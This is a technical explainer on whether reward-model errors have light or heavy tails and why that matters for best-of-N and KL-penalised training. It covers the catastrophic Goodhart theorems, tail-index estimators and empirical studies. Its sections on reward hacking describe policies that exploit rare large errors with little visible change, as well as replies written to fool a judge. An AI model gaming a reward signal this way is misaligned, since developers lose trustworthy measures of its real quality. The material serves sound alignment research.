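# Measuring whether reward-model errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed

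## Reward-model errors and why their tail shape matters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number meant to track how good people would judge the reply to be. Developers of chat assistants use this score in place of human graders, who could never read all the replies that a training run produces. The score is a prediction, so it has some error, which may be too small to matter on an ordinary reply. But developers use reward models to find or produce replies with unusually high scores, and a reply can score that high either because it is very good or because the reward model badly overrates it. Which reason is more common among the highest-scoring replies depends largely on how fast large errors become rare, which statisticians describe as the tail of the error distribution. In theory, pursuing higher scores can lead to anything from unlimited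 improvement to none at all, depending on the tail, so researchers have tried to measure the error tails of real reward models.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person sees one prompt with two replies and marks the better one, and developers collect many such pairs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual recipe. Developers take a language model, attach a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of the reply into a single number r, and adjust the network until preferred replies tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The statistical assumption behind this is the Bradley–Terry model, under which

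P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time when two scores differ by 1, and 88 percent of the time when they differ by 2. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs.

These formulas depend only on the gap between scores. Adding 100 to every reply's score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a raw score of 4 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. The error in a score is defined only once the score and the quantity it should track are on the same scale.

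Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at an altitude of 3,000 metres. One short reply gives the right answer, about 90 °C, and we set both its reward-model score and its true quality to 0. A second reply is fluent and neatly laid out but gives 100 °C. The reward model scores it at 2, which corresponds to a predicted 88 percent chance that people would prefer it to the first reply. Careful judges with time to check would prefer it only about 5 percent of the time, which corresponds to −3 on the same scale. The proxy score is S = 2, the true quality is V = −3, and the error is X = S − V = 5. Researchers cannot observe V in practice, so they use a stand-in, such as a human grade, a known correct answer, or the score of a larger "gold" reward model that they treat as the truth.

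### How optimization uses the score

The simplest way to exploit a reward model is best-of-N. A language model, the base policy, produces N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest S. As Lambert stresses, this leaves the language model unchanged, but it does change which replies reach the user, and the effect grows quickly with N. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64, roughly half of the winners come from the top 1 percent of the base policy's scores. Those winners hardly depend on how well the reward model ranks the other 99 percent.

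The other route is reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust the policy itself so that it produces high-scoring replies. They usually add a penalty for straying from the base policy and measure the distance as a KL divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π is the new policy, π₀ the base policy and the sum runs over all possible replies y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training then aims at the largest value of E[S] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where the number β sets how much each nat costs. Best-of-N has a KL divergence too, log N − (N − 1)/N when no two scores tie, so that picking the best of 1,000 replies moves the output distribution by only 5.9 nats. The hope behind the penalty is that a policy close to the base policy stays among replies on which the reward model is still accurate.

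### Light, heavy and bounded tails

The survival function F̄(x) = P(X > x) is the probability that the error X exceeds x. A tail is bounded if F̄ reaches zero at some finite x. It is light if F̄ falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0, which includes the normal distribution, the exponential distribution and every bounded tail. It is heavy if F̄ falls more slowly than every such exponential, meaning that e^(ax)·F̄(x) grows without limit for every a > 0. The table gives the probability that a draw exceeds a given multiple of the distribution's scale parameter for a normal distribution, an exponential distribution, and a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with a power-law tail.

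| Multiple of scale | Normal | Exponential | Student-t (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 14 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 71 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 400 | 1 in 220 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 940 |

The light-tailed exponential distribution produces more values above two and four times the scale than the heavy-tailed Student-t does. The order reverses somewhere between four and five times the scale, so someone with a few dozen draws from each could easily misjudge which has the heavier tail.

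Heavy tails need not be power laws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of distributions whose survival function falls roughly like exp(−x^θ). The tail is like a normal distribution's when θ = 2, exponential when θ = 1, and heavy when θ is below 1. The largest of n draws grows like (log n)^(1/θ). If the survival function is exactly exp(−x^θ), one draw in 1,000 exceeds 2.6 when θ = 2, 6.9 when θ = 1, and 48 when θ = ½.

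Strictly speaking, no deployed reward model has a heavy tail, because it accepts only finitely many texts, up to some maximum length, and so has a highest possible score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well over the range it covers. The practical question is how well such a curve fits over that range, above all in the part that selection and training can reach.

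### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The title of that paper refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues, who also tested two open reward models, first asked a mathematical question: does a KL penalty protect true quality when the score contains errors? For heavy-tailed errors it need not. If the proxy score under the base policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, some policy π achieves

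E_π[S] > M and KL(π‖π₀) < ε.

The proof constructs a policy by raising the total probability of replies that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, while keeping relative probabilities unchanged among the replies above t and among those below it. The mean score rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of the replies now scores t or more. The KL divergence is at most (c/t)·log(1/F̄(t)), where F̄ is now the survival function of the score. With a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence tends to zero as t rises. With an exponential tail of scale 1, log(1/F̄(t)) equals t and the divergence approaches c nats. With a standard normal tail, it grows like ct/2.

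Suppose the base policy's scores follow the Student-t distribution in the table, with scale 1. A policy that draws one reply in 100 from those scoring above 1,000, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the mean score by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. Drawing one reply in 100,000 from those scoring above a million raises the mean by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Anyone who read a sample of this second policy's replies would almost certainly see nothing unusual.

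By a companion theorem, if true quality V is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its average. As the divergence goes to zero, E_π[V] approaches its value under the base policy. The policy's proxy score grows without limit but its true quality does not improve, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Both theorems hold regardless of how X and V are related.

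An earlier version of the work appeared as an essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI-safety research. A commenter objected to the word "catastrophic", saying that ending up where one started is not very bad and that a company might even find the result reassuring. One of the essay's writers replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill while it learns another, and that a training method has failed if it leaves a model no better aligned than before.

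A larger reservation is that the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence will more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty, which leaves room for quality to grow too. They worry more about the common practice of holding the divergence at a fixed level during training. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its normal replies, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Once the average score is high, giving up quality to exploit larger errors raises the score more than exploiting errors less often, so quality will probably fall.

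A different penalty can prevent this failure. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more probable a reply has become, so a huge increase on a very rare reply adds little to it. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a Rényi divergence, which averages a power of that ratio. They prove that, for tails in their exp(−x^θ) family, a fixed limit on this divergence allows the score to rise only by a finite amount. In the example above, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 11 nats. Bounding the score also works against this failure, but it doesn't help best-of-N if it preserves the order of the scores, because best-of-N uses only the order.

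Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result, provided that X is independent of V. The policy that maximizes E[S] − β·KL multiplies the base probability of each reply by a factor proportional to e^(S/β). Since S = V + X, the factor splits into e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), and under independence the second part leaves the distribution of V alone. Quality then rises exactly as much as if developers had optimized V directly with the same β. If V is normal with variance 1, for instance, its average under the new policy is 1/β. Kwa and colleagues conclude that when V has no upper limit,

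E[V] → ∞ as β → 0.

They state this result for light tails in general, but exponential tails need separate treatment. If the errors are exponential with scale b, the average of e^(S/β) is infinite and no best policy exists when β is at or below b. The result holds for errors whose tail falls faster than every exponential.

### Why an extreme score points to quality or to error

The same paper has two more theorems, about keeping only replies with S ≥ t and applying no penalty, which is closer to best-of-N. If X and V are independent, X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then E[V | S ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, then E[V | S ≥ t] grows without limit.

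*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the difference by comparing the ways quality V and error X can add up to an extreme score. Suppose that V and X have the same distribution and that V + X = 6. If both densities fall like exp(−x²/2), an even split of 3 and 3 lowers the log density by 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 nats, while an uneven split of 6 and 0 lowers it by 18. The even split is far more likely, so a high score comes with some real quality. If both densities fall like exp(−√x), the even split lowers the log density by 3.5 nats and the uneven split by 2.4. The typical extreme score is then nearly all quality or nearly all error, and if one of the two has a heavier tail, it accounts for almost every case as the threshold rises. For exponential densities, both splits lower the log density by 6 nats, and no split is more likely than another.

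### Bounded quality: three limits

Quality is bounded on many tasks. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them. For this setting, Gui and colleagues assume that V is bounded and that S = V + X, with X independent of V, and work out what happens to best-of-N as N grows.

The answer turns on how much log-probability each further unit of error costs far out in the tail. Let p be the density of X, and let λ be the limit of −d/dx log p(x) as x goes to infinity, assuming the limit exists. The average quality of the selected reply then tends to

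E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)],

which is the average of V after reweighting every quality level by e^(λV). Normal errors have λ = ∞, and selection approaches the best quality available. Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially on both sides, have λ = 1/b for scale b, and quality levels off between the base average and the maximum. Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors have λ = 0, and quality returns to the base average, as though the reward model had picked at random.

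Suppose, for example, that V is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for an incorrect one, and that half of the base policy's replies are correct. A reply with score s is either correct with an error of s − 1 or incorrect with an error of s. Since the base policy produces both kinds equally often, the odds that the reply is correct are p(s − 1)/p(s). Increasing N raises the winning score s, so the effect of a large N depends on how this ratio behaves at large s.

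If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the odds that a reply scoring s is correct are e^(s − ½). A reply that scores 3 is correct with probability 0.92, and one that scores 5 is correct with probability 0.99. As N grows, the probability that the selected reply is correct tends to 1, but slowly, because the highest of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N). Each further gain requires multiplying N by a large factor.

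With Laplace errors of scale 1, the odds are e to 1 at every score above 1, so the probability is e/(1 + e), about 0.73, whether the score is 2 or 200. Once the winning score is above 1, drawing more samples can raise it but gives no more information about the reply.

With Student-t errors (three degrees of freedom, scale 1), the odds that a reply with score s is correct are ((3 + s²)/(3 + (s − 1)²))². The probability that it is correct peaks at about 0.76 near a score of 2.3, then falls to 0.68 at a score of 5, 0.60 at 10 and 0.51 at 100. An error of 100 is hardly less likely than an error of 99, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about whether the reply is correct. The best N is 11. Based on the convergence figures that Gui and colleagues report, the probability that the selected reply is correct is about 0.66 at N = 100, 0.58 at N = 1,000 and 0.52 at N = 100,000, and it approaches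 0.5 as N grows. The best N is smaller when the tail is heavier. It is 5 with one degree of freedom and between 22 and 24 with five.

Their simulations, with quality spread evenly over a bounded range and N up to 512, largely follow the same pattern. Quality peaked and then declined in every setting with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, even though the tail is still a power law and the eventual limit is still the base average. The tail class determines the limit, but getting close to it can take far more samples than anyone draws in practice.

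### The independence assumption

The favorable results above and the three limits all depend on the assumption that X is independent of V, meaning that a reply's true quality gives no information about the reward model's error on it. Commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* challenged this assumption first. One argued that proxies usually fail because they behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A capable judge may rate ordinary research proposals well but still be fooled by one written to manipulate the judge, and that kind of error does not behave like independent noise. The essay's writers agreed that the assumption is strong, and Kwa and colleagues say in the paper that real reward models seem to violate it. The experiments described in later sections test it.

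If X is independent of V, a better reply is at least as likely as a worse one to get the highest score, whatever the tail of X looks like. Best-of-N therefore does at least as well on average as a random pick, at any N. This is easy to check on data. If a reward model's top-scoring replies are worse than the base policy's average, its errors depend on quality. Measuring the tail alone would not reveal that dependence.

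## How a tail index is fitted to scores, and how the fit misleads

To estimate how fast large errors become rare, a researcher starts with a finite list of numbers, such as the proxy scores of 30,000 replies from a base policy or, where some stand-in for true quality exists, the errors in those scores. Statisticians developed the usual tools largely to study things like floods and insurance losses. Some are plots that a person judges by eye, and others estimate the tail index ξ. All of them work well on a clean power law, but they are much less reliable near the border between light and heavy tails, which is the border that matters for best-of-N and for KL penalties.

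### Plots of the tail

A log-survival plot shows, for each value x, the logarithm of the fraction of observations above x. Exponential data fall on a straight line, normal data bend downward, and heavy-tailed data flatten out. These shapes reflect how much x must increase for the fraction to fall tenfold. For an exponential distribution with scale 1, the increase is always 2.3. For a standard normal distribution, x increases by 1.04 as the fraction falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, then by 0.76 and 0.63 over the next two tenfold drops. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the same three increases are 2.9, 5.7 and 12.0.

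If the horizontal axis is logarithmic too, a power law becomes a straight line with slope −1/ξ. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (Rácz, Ruppert and Filip, 2020) recommends the survival plot over a histogram, because a histogram's shape depends on the choice of bins and its tail bins contain very few observations. It also warns that a log-normal sample is hard to tell from a power law on this plot. The log-normal curve steepens, but a finite sample ends long before this becomes obvious.

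A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot compares each observation with the value at the same rank in a reference distribution. A straight line means the data have the reference shape, apart from shift and scale, and an upward bend at the right end means they have a heavier tail. The exponential Q-Q plot is the log-survival plot with its axes swapped. The normal Q-Q plot is more familiar but easier to misread, because exponential data bend upward on it even though they are light-tailed. Their slope rises from 2.2 to 3.0 to 3.7 over the three tenfold steps above. An upward bend on a normal plot therefore rules out a normal tail but doesn't establish a heavy one, which must also keep getting steeper on the exponential plot.

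The far end of either plot has only a few points. The largest of 30,000 exponential draws would have to be about 10.3 to fall on the line, but in 90% of samples it is between 9.2 and 13.3, so a single outlier there is weak evidence about the tail.

### The Hill estimator

The most common numerical estimate goes back to the statistician Bruce Hill in 1975. Sort the observations from largest to smallest, x₍₁₎ ≥ x₍₂₎ ≥ …, choose a number k, and compute

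H(k) = (1/k) · Σ log(x₍ᵢ₎ / x₍ₖ₊₁₎), with i running from 1 to k.

The (k+1)-th largest observation is the threshold, and each of the k larger observations is divided by it. If the tail above the threshold is an exact power law, the logarithms of these ratios follow an exponential distribution with mean ξ. Their average, H(k), then estimates ξ with a standard error of ξ/√k. For example, if the three largest values are 8, 6 and 5 and the fourth is 4, the logarithms of 8/4, 6/4 and 5/4 are 0.69, 0.41 and 0.22, so H(3) = 0.44.

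None of the ratios can be below 1, so H(k) comes out positive for any positive data (unless the top values are all tied). A light tail has ξ at or below zero, which the estimator can never return. How far off it is on exponential data follows from a formula of Gardes and Girard (2011), in *Comparison of Weibull tail-coefficient estimators*. With n draws and t = log(n/k), the average Hill value is very nearly

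e^t · ∫ e^(−s)/s ds, with s running from t to infinity.

For 30,000 draws, this gives 0.32 at the top 3,000, 0.18 at the top 300 and 0.13 at the top 30. The usual standard error at the top 300 is about 0.01, so a researcher who relied on it would report a power law with ξ between 0.16 and 0.20 and be quite sure that ξ is not zero. One of Kwa and colleagues' Hill plots for a reward model is near 0.20.

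The table gives average Hill values for 30,000 draws from five distributions.

| Distribution | Tail | True ξ | Top 3,000 | Top 300 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | light | 0 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Exponential | light | 0 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Log-normal (σ = 1) | heavy | 0 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Student-t (3 degrees of freedom) | heavy | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Pareto (exact power law) | heavy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

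On an exact power law, the choice of k hardly matters and more data helps. *Fast Tail Index Estimation for Power Law Distributions in R* (2020) shows this on 100,000 Pareto draws, where the estimate settles at the true value as k grows. As k shrinks, the Student-t estimates start too high and then level off. The exponential estimates keep falling, but so slowly (roughly as 1/log(n/k)) that cutting k tenfold only lowers them from 0.18 to 0.13.

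A log-normal distribution has a heavy tail, but its tail index is zero. In the log-normal row, the Hill estimate from the top 30 values averages 0.28, against 0.34 for the Student-t. The standard error is about 0.06, so one sample could not distinguish the two distributions. As a rule of thumb, Rácz and colleagues suggest considering models other than a power law when the Hill estimate is below 0.3, unless theory gives a firm reason to expect a power law.

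Gardes and Girard estimate a different quantity from ξ, which suits this question better. They divide the Hill value by the value that exponential data would give at the same k. For a tail that falls like exp(−x^θ), the family that Zhang and colleagues used for rewards, this ratio tends to 1/θ. It is 1 for exponential data, tends to ½ for normal data, and exceeds 1 for heavy tails. At the top 300 in the table, the ratio is 0.71 for the normal, 1.85 for the log-normal and 1.94 for the Student-t. The normal figure is still well above its limit of ½, but it is correctly below 1.

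Too small a k gives the estimate a large variance, while too large a k biases it by including observations from outside the tail (*Regression estimator for the tail index*, 2017). The standard advice, which Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) also follow in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, is to look for a range of k over which the estimate is stable. The Hill plot, a graph of H(k) against k, is used to find this range. However, estimates at neighbouring values of k share nearly all their data, so the curve wanders like a random walk and can look flat over a range of k by chance.

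Reward models add another difficulty, because the Hill value depends on where zero happens to lie in the scores. Multiplying all the data by a constant doesn't change the Hill value, but adding a constant does, since the value is roughly the average excess over the threshold divided by the threshold. Adding 10 to the four numbers in the small example lowers H(3) from 0.44 to 0.15. With the 30,000 exponential draws, adding 10 to every draw lowers the average Hill value at the top 300 from 0.18 to 0.06, and subtracting 4 raises it to 0.82, although the tail has the same shape in all three cases.

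Rácz, Kertész and Eisler (2009), in *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator*, found that shifting the data distorts the Hill estimate even for true power laws. In simulated samples of 10,000, a shift pushed the estimate in one direction and left fewer observations in the usable tail. They correct for this by estimating the shift together with the tail. A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so two reward models that agree on every preference can have very different Hill estimates.

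### The generalized Pareto fit

The other numerical method works with exceedances, the observations above a chosen threshold u, and uses only the amounts by which they exceed it. A theorem from the 1970s shows that for almost any continuous distribution these excesses approach a single family as u rises, the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

When ξ = 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ). σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. The tail follows a power law if ξ is positive and stops at u + σ/|ξ| if ξ is negative. At ξ = −1, the excesses are spread evenly up to that limit. Researchers usually fit both parameters by maximum likelihood, and the fitted ξ can be negative. Because the method subtracts u from every score, adding the same constant to the scores and to u doesn't change the fit.

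With n exceedances, the standard error of the fitted ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n if ξ is above −½. For the top 300 of the exponential draws, this is 0.058, and 95 percent of fits are between −0.11 and 0.11. Student-t data with three degrees of freedom would give a value around 0.3, about four standard errors above zero. Allowing ξ to take any sign makes the fit less precise. For an exact power law with ξ = 0.33 and 300 exceedances, the standard error is 0.077, compared with 0.019 for the Hill estimator.

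If the family fits above u, it also fits above every higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). Researchers can therefore refit at a series of thresholds and use a parameter stability plot to check that ξ stays constant.

The two estimators can disagree widely on real data. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) applies both to 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padua. At a threshold of 16 millimetres, with about 545 exceedances, the Hill estimate is 0.51 and the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.08. The Hill plot has a stretch below about 150 exceedances that looks stable, but its values there are well above the maximum-likelihood ones. The paper reviews more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and finds none entirely satisfactory. It points out that there is no correct threshold in most data, because the ordinary observations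 merge gradually into the tail.

A value of ξ near zero is also harder to interpret than it looks. Belzile and Davison fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to ten million normal exceedances at each of three thresholds. The normal distribution has ξ = 0 in the limit, but the fits gave −0.123 above the 90th percentile, −0.117 above the 95th and −0.088 above the 99th. The limit is simply too far out for any sample to reach. What a fit tracks instead is closer to a local shape,

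ξ(x) = d/dx [F̄(x)/p(x)],

where F̄ is the survival function and p the density. The local shape is 0 everywhere for an exponential distribution and constant for a Pareto. At the 99th percentile it is −0.13 for a normal and +0.25 for a log-normal with σ = 1, though both have a tail index of zero. A tail that falls like exp(−x^0.8), which is heavy, has a local shape of only 0.05 there. With 300 exceedances, that is less than one standard error from zero.

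Normal, exponential and log-normal errors all have ξ = 0, but each leads to a different one of the three limits that Gui and colleagues derived for best-of-N. Definitions of "light-tailed" also vary. Lecture slides by Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) apply the term to the whole ξ = 0 class, including log-normal. A reader who finds "light-tailed, ξ ≈ 0" in a paper should check which definition the paper uses.

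### Five checks on four language models

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examines how easily these methods go wrong on the output of language models. Zhou asked whether two models can have the same average toxicity, both overall and among their worst tenth of replies, and still differ in the shape of the tail. The study used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each model wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings that tend to draw out offensive text. Detoxify, an open classifier, then gave each continuation a probability of being toxic.

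Zhou fixed five checks before the full runs, and a pair of models had to pass all of them:

- The averages must match: the 95 percent interval for their difference must lie within ±0.10 on the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)).
- The averages over the worst tenth must match in the same way, within ±0.20.
- Each model must have enough exceedances, with a minimum of 500.
- A goodness-of-fit test (Anderson–Darling) must not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
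- The fitted ξ must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points.

A pair that passed would count as having different tail shapes only if the 95 percent intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

The number of exceedances needed follows from the standard error. The difference between two independent fits has a standard error of (1 + ξ)·√(2/n). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5 percent significance level, Δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

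n ≥ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / Δ².

When ξ is near zero, detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between models requires about 1,570 exceedances per model. A difference of 0.20 requires 393, and one of 0.05 requires 6,280. If the tail starts at the 95th percentile, getting 1,570 exceedances takes 31,400 prompts, slightly more than the 30,000 that Zhou used. Heavier tails require more exceedances because the required number is proportional to (1 + ξ)². At ξ = 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.10 requires nearly 5,700 per model.

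These are minimum figures, because Zhou's rule for declaring a difference is stricter than the significance test behind the formula. On simulated data with 1,500 exceedances per group, a true difference of 0.15 met the rule 90 percent of the time. A true difference of exactly 0.10 met it less than half the time, because about half the estimated differences fall below the required 0.10. When there was no true difference, at most 4 percent of the simulated pairs met the rule.

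### A difference that disappeared with more data

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared Qwen with a noisy copy of itself. The copy had random noise, a quarter the size of the typical signal, added to the numbers that represent the input words. The fitted ξ was 0.69 for the clean model and 0.97 for the noisy one, a difference of 0.28. All the fits comfortably passed the goodness-of-fit test. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

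This is because the top 5 percent of 2,000 prompts is only 100 exceedances. With ξ around 0.8, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the difference between two such fits, so the pilot's result was barely one standard error from zero. Passing the fit test did not make the result more reliable, since 100 points are compatible with a wide range of generalized Pareto curves. Zhou presents this as a false positive that a naive analysis would have published. But even a basic check would have cast doubt on it, because the two 95 percent intervals, 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33, overlapped widely.

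### Scores piled against a ceiling

The fitted values of ξ for the four models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21 on the full runs, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of the toxicity probabilities. These values would mean extremely heavy tails, and a power law with ξ of 1 or more has no finite mean. But probabilities cannot exceed 1, so their mean must be finite. The goodness-of-fit test also rejected three of the four fits. Zhou then converted the probabilities to logits, which have no upper limit, and refitted above the 99th percentile. The estimates became −0.004 for Qwen, −0.055 and −0.099 for the two Llama models, and −0.179 for Mistral-Nemo, and all four fits passed the test.

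Zhou attributes the false reading to the ceiling at 1. That is clearly right for Mistral-Nemo above the 99th percentile, where 14 percent of the exceedances lay above 0.9. There the fit on raw probabilities gave ξ = −1.01, so the same model's scores appeared to have a very heavy tail at one threshold and a hard limit at another. Zhou shows that ξ tends to −1 as the threshold approaches the ceiling, because the scores crowded just below the ceiling dominate the exceedances. The likelihood is then highest for the member of the family that fills the remaining gap evenly, which has ξ = −1. The scores near the ceiling carry little information about how toxic the texts are. A threat in a piece of fiction, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument all received probabilities between 0.995 and 0.998.

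The large positive values probably have another cause, the conversion from logits to probabilities. In the pilot, the worst tenth of the clean Qwen model's continuations averaged a toxicity probability of only 0.02, so most exceedances were far below the ceiling. A probability that small is almost equal to e raised to the power of its logit, and exponentiating a variable with an exponential tail of scale b produces a power law with ξ = b. A light tail on the logit scale would therefore look like a power law on the probability scale, except near the ceiling. With either cause, the tail index depends on the scale as well as on the texts. The logit estimates are consistent with a light tail, and with 300 exceedances each, they could have come from something like a normal or an exponential distribution.

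Two other papers handle ceilings differently. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which studies similarity scores in search systems, restricts the fit to ξ ≤ 0 because scores with a maximum of 1 cannot have a power-law tail. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) takes rewards r between 0 and 1 and applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r). Rewards spread evenly just below 1 then give ξ = 1, so these values cannot be compared with a tail index fitted to r itself. A survival plot is a good first check for any bounded score. When Rácz, Ruppert and Filip simulated a light detector that saturates, the survival plot showed a sharp cut-off at the limit, whereas the histogram had only a slightly taller last bar.

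Raw reward-model scores usually have no such ceiling, as Zhou notes about the models Kwa and colleagues tested. The problem returns when developers squash scores into a 0-to-1 range or use a judge that grades on a fixed scale.

### A difference at one threshold only

With the scores on the logit scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. Only one of the 30 comparisons had non-overlapping intervals and passed the first four checks. It was between Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B at the 97th percentile, where their ξ values differed by 0.139. The same pair failed at the other four thresholds, and the stability check rejected it. Over a wider scan from the 70th percentile upward, Qwen's ξ had a standard deviation of 0.168, which is larger than the difference between the two models.

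However, that check can also reject models whose tails are stable. Suppose two models had perfect generalized Pareto tails with ξ near zero, so that the true ξ was the same at every threshold. Moving from the 97th to the 99th percentile cuts the exceedances from 900 to 300, and the estimate would typically move by about 0.047 through chance alone. With a tolerance of 0.05 on both sides and for both models, the check would reject such a pair about half the time. It protects against picking a lucky threshold, but it would also discard many real differences. Zhou acknowledges that the tolerance is a rule of thumb without a theoretical basis.

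### How far the negative result reaches

In the final comparison, at the 99th percentile of the logits, none of the six pairs met all the requirements. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B met the requirement for similar averages, and their tail indices differed by 0.095 with overlapping intervals. Zhou had planned to use the 95th percentile but switched to the 99th after seeing that it was the only one at which all four fits passed.

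Changing the threshold left about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than Zhou's own minimum of 500. By the formula above, 300 exceedances give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.23 or larger. The stability check could not be run in full, because no threshold lies two percentage points above the 99th percentile. Zhou describes the outcome as no detected effect in the one pair available. The result supports no stronger claim, because a real difference of 0.1 or 0.15 could easily have been missed.

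Zhou also rescored the saved continuations by their improbability under Qwen, a measure with no upper limit. The generalized Pareto distribution failed the fit test for every model at all three thresholds tried. The highest-scoring continuations included a stray end marker, some JavaScript in the middle of a sentence and some oddly worded instructions. Such a tail is a mixture of unrelated kinds of text, and a single ξ does not describe it. A reward model's highest scores could well be a mixture too, if several unrelated flaws each produce some of them.

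The study measured toxicity scores without human grades or correct answers to compare them with, so it does not estimate a reward model's errors. It covers four models and one set of prompts, and it found no real case in which tail shape distinguished two models. The checks have caught false positives on real data, but so far only simulations have tested whether they accept a true difference.

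## A direct test of two open reward models

Kwa and colleagues made the first attempt to measure these tails on real reward models in their paper with the theorems on KL penalties, presented at NeurIPS in December 2024. They sampled scores from two open reward models and judged the shape of the upper tail from plots. They then searched for texts with extreme scores, since a random sample contains few of them. They concluded that the scores of both models look light-tailed, though for one the evidence comes entirely from meaningless strings.

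### The models and the samples

The smaller reward model has 1.4 billion parameters and was built by the OpenAssistant project from the language model Pythia. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, has 7 billion and comes from researchers at Berkeley. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher.

Kwa and colleagues gave these models two kinds of text. The first was 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), with each token picked uniformly at random. The second was 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens from Llama 2 7B-chat, run at temperature 1, so it drew each token with exactly the probability it gave that token. Each of these sequences began with five random tokens, with no user question before them, and Llama continued from there.

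Both reward models scored random sequences, but only Starling scored Llama's writing. (The paper's main text names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer of the random sequences, while the caption of the plots names Starling. Starling's developers trained it from Llama 2 7B-chat, which may explain the slip.)

| Reward model | Texts | Normal Q-Q plot | Exponential Q-Q plot | Hill plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
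| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | close to a straight line | none given | none given |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences | heavier than normal | fits a light or a heavy tail, with one outlier | near 0.20 at larger k, erratic at smaller k |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 sequences by Llama | close to a straight line | bends downward | never settles |

### Scores on random tokens

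Pythia's scores on random tokens look normal in both the histogram and the normal Q-Q plot. A normal tail is much lighter than an exponential one, so this would be good news if training started from this distribution.

But chat models don't write random tokens. Strings of a thousand random tokens are all similar gibberish, and any score that adds up many small influences from such a string will tend toward a normal distribution, however the reward model scores real sentences. The test could not detect a flaw such as overrating flattering or confidently wrong replies, because none of the 30,000 sequences would contain such a reply.

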